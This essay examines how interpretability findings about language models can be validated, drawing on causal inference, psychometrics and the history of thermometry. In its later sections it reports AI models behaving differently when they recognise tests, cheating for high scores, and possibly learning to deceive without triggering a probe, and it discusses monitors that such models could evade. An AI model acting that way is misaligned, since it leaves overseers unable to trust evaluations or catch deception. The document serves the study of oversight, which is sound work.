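Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then testing the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ten pixels showing a watermark affect a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this works only for narrow questions. Another approach is to score groups of inputs together.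 *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that group scores can succeed.

### Stating the assumptions

Each of these failures involves an assumption that researchers could have stated. Someone who swaps activations assumes that the swap doesn't open up a dormant pathway, and someone who names a sparse autoencoder's features as causes assumes that those features are the model's own units. Lin and Liu want researchers to say when a paper makes a causal claim, explain what evidence is supposed to single out the cause, and list their assumptions. They also want researchers to stress-test at least one assumption and say how the conclusions would change if it failed. They borrow the practice from economics, where researchers are expected to defend the assumptions behind causal claims.

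Their main complaint, summed up as "Validation is not identification," is that researchers report a good test score when they should defend an assumption. To see how common this is, they examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section on identifying assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them separate.

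We can't infer from these figures how common the practice is across the field, because one person coded the ten papers and the sample wasn't random. A second audit, with two coders and 30 papers, also found no sections on identifying assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find such a section in the main text. They also agreed on only 57% of papers about how fully the assumptions were disclosed. The first audit is therefore more informative, despite being smaller.

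Disclosing assumptions would tell other people what to challenge. If the 2023 paper that proposed a circuit for the sentences about Mary and John had listed its assumptions, critics could have started testing them at once. Disclosure wouldn't make the assumptions true, though. Sutter and colleagues could state that they assume linear maps and still have no proof that this is the right restriction.

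Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating and the interventions that define it, and then to describe the set of explanations that fit their evidence equally well. For example, suppose changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse harmful requests. This shows that the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against a new way of tricking the model. To claim that it will work, researchers need reasons to think the new prompts resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.

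Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Researchers can therefore identify only what the interactions available to them reveal. This is a reason for optimism about neural networks, since researchers can intervene on any part of them, but they still have to think of the intervention that would reveal the difference.

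### Preferring simpler explanations

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they choose partly by simplicity and other explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for interpretability. In the framework of questions, candidates and errors, such virtues either exclude some candidates in advance or give some more initial weight than others.

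Preferring simpler explanations can help when too many complicated ones fit the data, as with very flexible probes and maps. But this preference fails in the two-component network. "Only A" and "only B" are equally simple, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the components alike can choose between them. On ordinary runs alone, preferring simplicity would also eliminate "either is enough", the only explanation that fits the results of the further deletions.

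Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their small networks either. They ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. One possible answer is that people understand short explanations better. That is a good reason to present a short explanation, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is true. An explanation that looks simple in one set of coordinates may also look complicated in another, as the roles of the three hidden units do after a rotation.

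### Reporting every explanation that fits

Researchers can also report every explanation the evidence allows instead of choosing one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this approach, which is similar to how medical researchers report a range of plausible effects instead of a single number. For the two-component network tested only on ordinary runs, researchers would report that A alone, B alone or both together could be responsible.

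Reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence seems the most accurate course, and it can still be useful because they may have in common what the user wants to know. If 40 circuits in a lending model are consistent with the evidence and all of them use postcode, an auditor asking whether the model uses postcode has an answer, even though nobody can say which circuit is the right one. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Competing explanations of a network are more troublesome when they fit every case tested so far but predict different results for the next one.

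The main obstacle is finding every explanation that fits the evidence. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons, but in a large model researchers can report only the explanations their search happened to find. All 40 circuits might use postcode because the search method favoured circuits that do. The auditor can guard against this without choosing between the circuits, by changing the postcode on real applications and seeing whether the decisions change. No similar test exists for a claim about the model's internal reasoning, so explanations that nobody has thought of remain a reason to doubt it.

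## Making the case for a particular use

An auditor who only wants to know whether a lending model uses postcode doesn't need to know which of 40 possible circuits is right, but a developer who plans to edit the circuit does. The evidence people need for a finding therefore depends on how they intend to use it. Psychologists came to a similar view after decades of trying to justify tests of things that nobody can observe, such as anxiety, and their approach carries over fairly well to interpretability.

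### How psychologists validate a test

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four types of validity, which Cronbach and Meehl explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Predictive and concurrent validity both rely on a criterion. For example, a psychologist can validate a test for trainee pilots by correlating their scores with separate records of how well they fly. Content validity concerns whether the questions are a fair sample of the subject. Construct validity is for traits that have no criterion.

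Nobody has a trusted measure of anxiety to compare a new questionnaire against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed setting out how the trait should relate to other things and checking whether the scores fit. For example, anxiety scores should rise before an exam and fall after effective treatment. If they don't, either the questionnaire or the theory of anxiety is wrong. This web of expected relations is called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

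Anyone who knows French can check a probe for whether a text is in French. A probe for deception that a model never admits to has no criterion to check it against, so researchers have to test what should follow if the probe is right. This is hard to do well. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to do it, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

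The vocabulary can confuse people who move between psychology and interpretability. Psychologists use "reliability" for consistency, such as when someone gets the same score twice or two wordings of a question get the same answer, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes. Interpretability researchers would call this stability. Validity is whether the scores mean what people take them to mean.

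Many psychologists now hold that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a language model that endorses the statement "I worry about the future". An anxiety questionnaire validated on people doesn't stay valid when a language model fills it in, because human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that can come to harm.

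The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a method, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt to machine learning:

1. Define the conclusion you want to draw from the scores.
2. List the conditions under which the scores would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

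Kane compares the argument to a bridge with several spans. If one span fails, the conclusion is unsupported, however strong the others are, and broader conclusions need more spans.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the method to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had taken rising ImageNet scores as evidence that models were getting better at classifying images in general. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set in the same way as the original, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which model is better but poor evidence of how often a model will be right on other photographs.

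### A probe that flags deception

Suppose a company trains a probe on activations recorded while its model gave honest and dishonest answers. It wants to run the probe on every reply the deployed model writes and have people read those that score high. The argument that a high score justifies having someone read the reply has four steps.

| Link | Evidence it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
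| A high score indicates deception | Accuracy on new examples in which honest and dishonest answers match in topic, length and tone | The probe responds to the subjects that liars in the examples discussed, or to honest mistakes |
| The model uses what the probe reads | Changing that activity changes whether the model deceives, and little else | The information is left over from reading the prompt, or the change activates a dormant pathway |
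| The probe works in new situations | Tests on real conversations, long tasks, other languages and later versions of the model | The model lied on instruction in the examples, but lies for its own reasons in use |
| A flag justifies reading the reply | Detection and false alarm rates in real use, how common deception is, and the cost of each kind of mistake | There are so many false alarms that reviewers stop paying attention |

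The company may not need every link. A smoke detector works although smoke doesn't cause the fire, and a probe could likewise detect deception from activity that merely accompanies it. But evidence that the model uses this activity also supports the next link, because if the model can't deceive without the activity, it is less likely to disappear in an unfamiliar situation. Someone investigating why the model lied does need evidence that the model uses the activity, because that is the claim under investigation.

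The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that the probe works in new situations, because the company has no list of the deceptive replies its model has written. Testing on planted deception can help, though it may not resemble the natural kind. More testing on examples like those used in training would add almost nothing, even if the probe scored well. The company could also undermine this part of the case by training the model to avoid flagged replies, since the model might learn to deceive without leaving the trace the probe detects.

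An invented example shows how much the last link depends on the decision. Suppose the model writes a million replies a day, 100 of them deceptive. The probe flags 80 of these and 0.5% of the honest replies, or about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 64 is right. The probe would still help reviewers greatly, because reading the 5,080 flagged replies would turn up 80 deceptive ones a day, while reading 5,080 chosen at random would turn up about one every two days. At two minutes a reply, either would take about 170 hours of work a day.

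If the company automatically blocked every flagged reply instead, it would block 5,000 honest replies to stop 80 deceptive ones, which may be unacceptable. The probe would be even less suitable for certifying that the model never deceives anyone. That would require knowing how much deception the probe misses, and the company knows the probe's detection rate only for deception it already knows about. Human review also works only if reviewers can recognise deception when they read a flagged reply.

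This method gives people a reason to stop checking once their remaining doubts, even if justified, wouldn't change the decision. A company that only wants a list of replies to read can stop much sooner than one that wants a certificate. The method doesn't refute the regress argument, since someone can always ask what supports the evidence behind each link.

### The thermometer and its first standard

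Stopping there still requires some evidence that people accept at the start. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists managed with a poor starting point. Early makers of thermometers couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, because that required knowing the temperature independently, and the thermometer was meant to measure it.

People first checked thermometers against their sense of touch. If the liquid in a tube generally rose when things felt hotter, the tube was a plausible indicator of heat. People then used the thermometer to correct their sense of touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The thermometer gives a single reading, and people came to trust it over their hands.

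Later scientists improved the instruments in the same way. They fixed a scale using the freezing and boiling points of water, but thermometers with different liquids disagreed between those points. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. Physicists then used Lord Kelvin's theoretical definition of temperature to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage relies on an earlier standard that nobody has proved correct, and may correct that standard.

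Behaviour is the obvious starting standard for interpretability. Like touch as a standard for temperature, it requires no special tools and is roughly right. An internal tool already seems to have corrected it in one case. Smith and colleagues, explaining why Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to practical problems, describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

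The corrected figure is still uncertain. Subtracting a direction disturbs a model, and models steered towards honesty sometimes admit to faults they don't have, so some of the 8% could come from the disturbance. But the figure is good evidence that the test result of 0% was misleading. Natural language autoencoders have since provided similar evidence for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned being tested more than 5% of the time, while the model's own written reasoning rarely mentioned it.

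Testing a method on simple models with known circuits is like checking a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water. Researchers know the right answer exactly, but only in a few cases, and a method that is right in those cases may be wrong in others.

Tools that decode a model's intermediate layers have also improved in stages, though perhaps not in every respect. The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one. Because activations in the middle may be organised quite differently, researchers developed the tuned lens, which learns a conversion for each layer by training to match the model's final output. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. This training made it better at predicting the model's output, but apparently worse at showing how the model got there.

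The newer Jacobian lens measures how strongly an activation pushes the model towards using each word later. It averages this influence over many positions in many texts, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate quantities that models use in their reasoning, though they describe the result as preliminary.

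The comparison with thermometers is encouraging but incomplete. Thermometers converged because they all measured one quantity, and nobody has shown that "what the model is thinking" is a single quantity. The way water boils also stayed the same while scientists improved their thermometers, but developers replace their models every few months, so a correction learned on one model may not apply to the next.

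### Five dimensions in one protocol

If no single standard is good enough, researchers can at least combine several tests. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating a method's findings and consider none of them sufficient by itself.

| Dimension | What researchers ask | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of intervening? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
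| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Overlap between the features found with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores below |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

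The scores for causal validity use a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Replacing a component's activity means substituting reference values, such as its average:

- Necessity = 1 − (score with the components replaced ÷ normal score)
- Sufficiency = score with everything else replaced ÷ normal score
- Specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and control behaviours

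Suppose that replacing some components lowers the score for a behaviour from 10 to 4 and changes the scores for two control behaviours by 1 and 3. Necessity is 0.6, and specificity is 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 3), which is also 0.6. Without the second control, specificity would have been about 0.86. High specificity therefore means little unless the researchers chose controls that the components might plausibly affect.

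The scores can also differ sharply. In the network where two components both copy the input, each component alone has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

Barez and colleagues' protocol has five steps. Researchers specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and what counts as success. They choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or supervised probes. They then apply the method under different random seeds and settings, evaluate it on all five dimensions, and report every result, including failures. For a probe, the recommended tests include measuring accuracy under different data distributions, intervening on the probe's direction, and searching for confounding factors that the training examples share. These tests correspond closely to the first three links in the case for the deception probe.

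The five dimensions don't cover the last link. A method could do well on all of them and still raise too many false alarms for the decision at hand, so the company would have to add its own estimate of error rates and costs.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their measures aren't the only reasonable ones, and their thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. The full protocol may require too many resources for large studies, and human evaluation is slow and subjective. A method may also do well on one task, such as recalling facts, and badly on another, such as reasoning. They offer the framework as a starting point for standardisation. It is most useful for showing what a paper leaves out, since one that reports only completeness and stability will have three blank rows.

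### Evaluating the metrics

Each of these dimensions needs a metric, and metrics for the same dimension can contradict each other. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and scored three kinds of heat map for faithfulness. The plain gradient ranked either best or worst, depending on the metric.

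Without correct explanations to compare against, Hedström and colleagues can't determine whether a metric measures faithfulness. They can still check whether it behaves sensibly, because they can see whether a change to the image or the weights alters the network's prediction. Their tool, MetaQuantus, runs two tests. The first adds noise too slight to change the prediction, and a good metric should give similar scores and rank the heat maps in the same order. The second changes the image or the network enough to alter the prediction, and a good metric should give clearly lower scores. The tool averages the results into a number between 0 and 1.

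None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet scored close to 1. Two of them measure faithfulness. Pixel-flipping, which alters the most important pixels first and measures how the prediction changes, scored 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of altering them, scored 0.48. After slight noise was added, faithfulness correlation kept each type of heat map in its original rank only about a third of the time. With only three types, a random order would have done about as well.

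Another metric, which measures how complex a heat map is, kept the ranking perfectly under slight noise, although the scores themselves shifted. The large disturbances changed the scores clearly, as they should, but made them worse in less than a quarter of cases.

MetaQuantus is more useful for rejecting metrics than for approving them, since a metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Its requirement that scores fall after a large disturbance is also debatable, because a method might explain a scrambled network's output as accurately as a normal one's. Still, a researcher choosing between the two faithfulness metrics now has a reason to prefer pixel-flipping, at least for image networks like these.

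### Beating simpler methods on real tasks

Smith and colleagues would rather avoid much of this by asking whether a tool helps with a task whose results people can check. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. They now think this was a mistake. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but they had no idea how useful a small reduction in error was.

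Some interpretability researchers now recommend proxy tasks, which give objective feedback and stand in for a goal that they can't yet measure. A proxy task is good if success on it would change their minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal. They learned more from such tasks than from reconstruction scores. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen information, though they helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for.

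Later results are mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten, efforts to use such features for practical work, including lie detection, generally failed to outperform simpler methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons, which can be used without extra training. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. So a company with plenty of labelled examples is probably better off training a classifier, while neurons may be more useful to one that doesn't know what to look for.

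Internal tools seem to compare best with other methods at finding unknown problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents on investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but such cheating often leaves evidence that others can check.

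Success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heat map, which highlights silly words whenever the model is wrong, would beat many genuine explanation methods at helping people spot errors. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, testing a method on a task validates it against a criterion. This works where there is a criterion, and the result transfers to hidden deception only if success at detecting known deception is a good guide to success at detecting hidden deception.

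Performance on a task can still be evidence about whether an explanation is true when researchers use the explanation to make a prediction that could fail. Smith and colleagues expected the probes to handle new data better because they thought an interpretable classifier would be more robust. The probes' failure to do so counts against that idea, or against the claim that those features were the right ones. Success would have supported both, though less strongly than it might seem, since a probe can do well for many reasons.

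Failing at a task doesn't show that an explanation is false either. One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argues that nobody could have predicted the most important breakthroughs from their uses, citing Newton and Darwin. That is a reason to keep funding some research without an immediate use, but someone choosing a monitor for a deployed model needs to know what works now.

### What laboratories rely on

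AI companies already have to make this choice. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

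In terms of the deception probe example, Anthropic is using these tools to help find problems, but it doesn't treat the lack of an alarm as proof that there are none. That seems right, since the descriptions contain many false details, though their recurring themes are true more often than the details are.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring by what it can detect from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI combines monitoring with other protections, such as isolated computers for training, so that it depends less on any single safeguard. Outsiders will soon examine the models' internals too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, including Goodfire. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI, mainly on monitoring and debugging training runs.

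Using several safeguards lowers the standard each one has to meet, but only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. An internal monitor is most valuable when a model reasons silently, because monitors that read the model's text will then miss things. It is also hardest to check then, since researchers often confirm its findings by comparing them with what the model wrote or did. Developers therefore have a reason to make these comparisons on current models, which still write out much of their reasoning, and to repeat them with each new model to see where the two kinds of monitor start to disagree.
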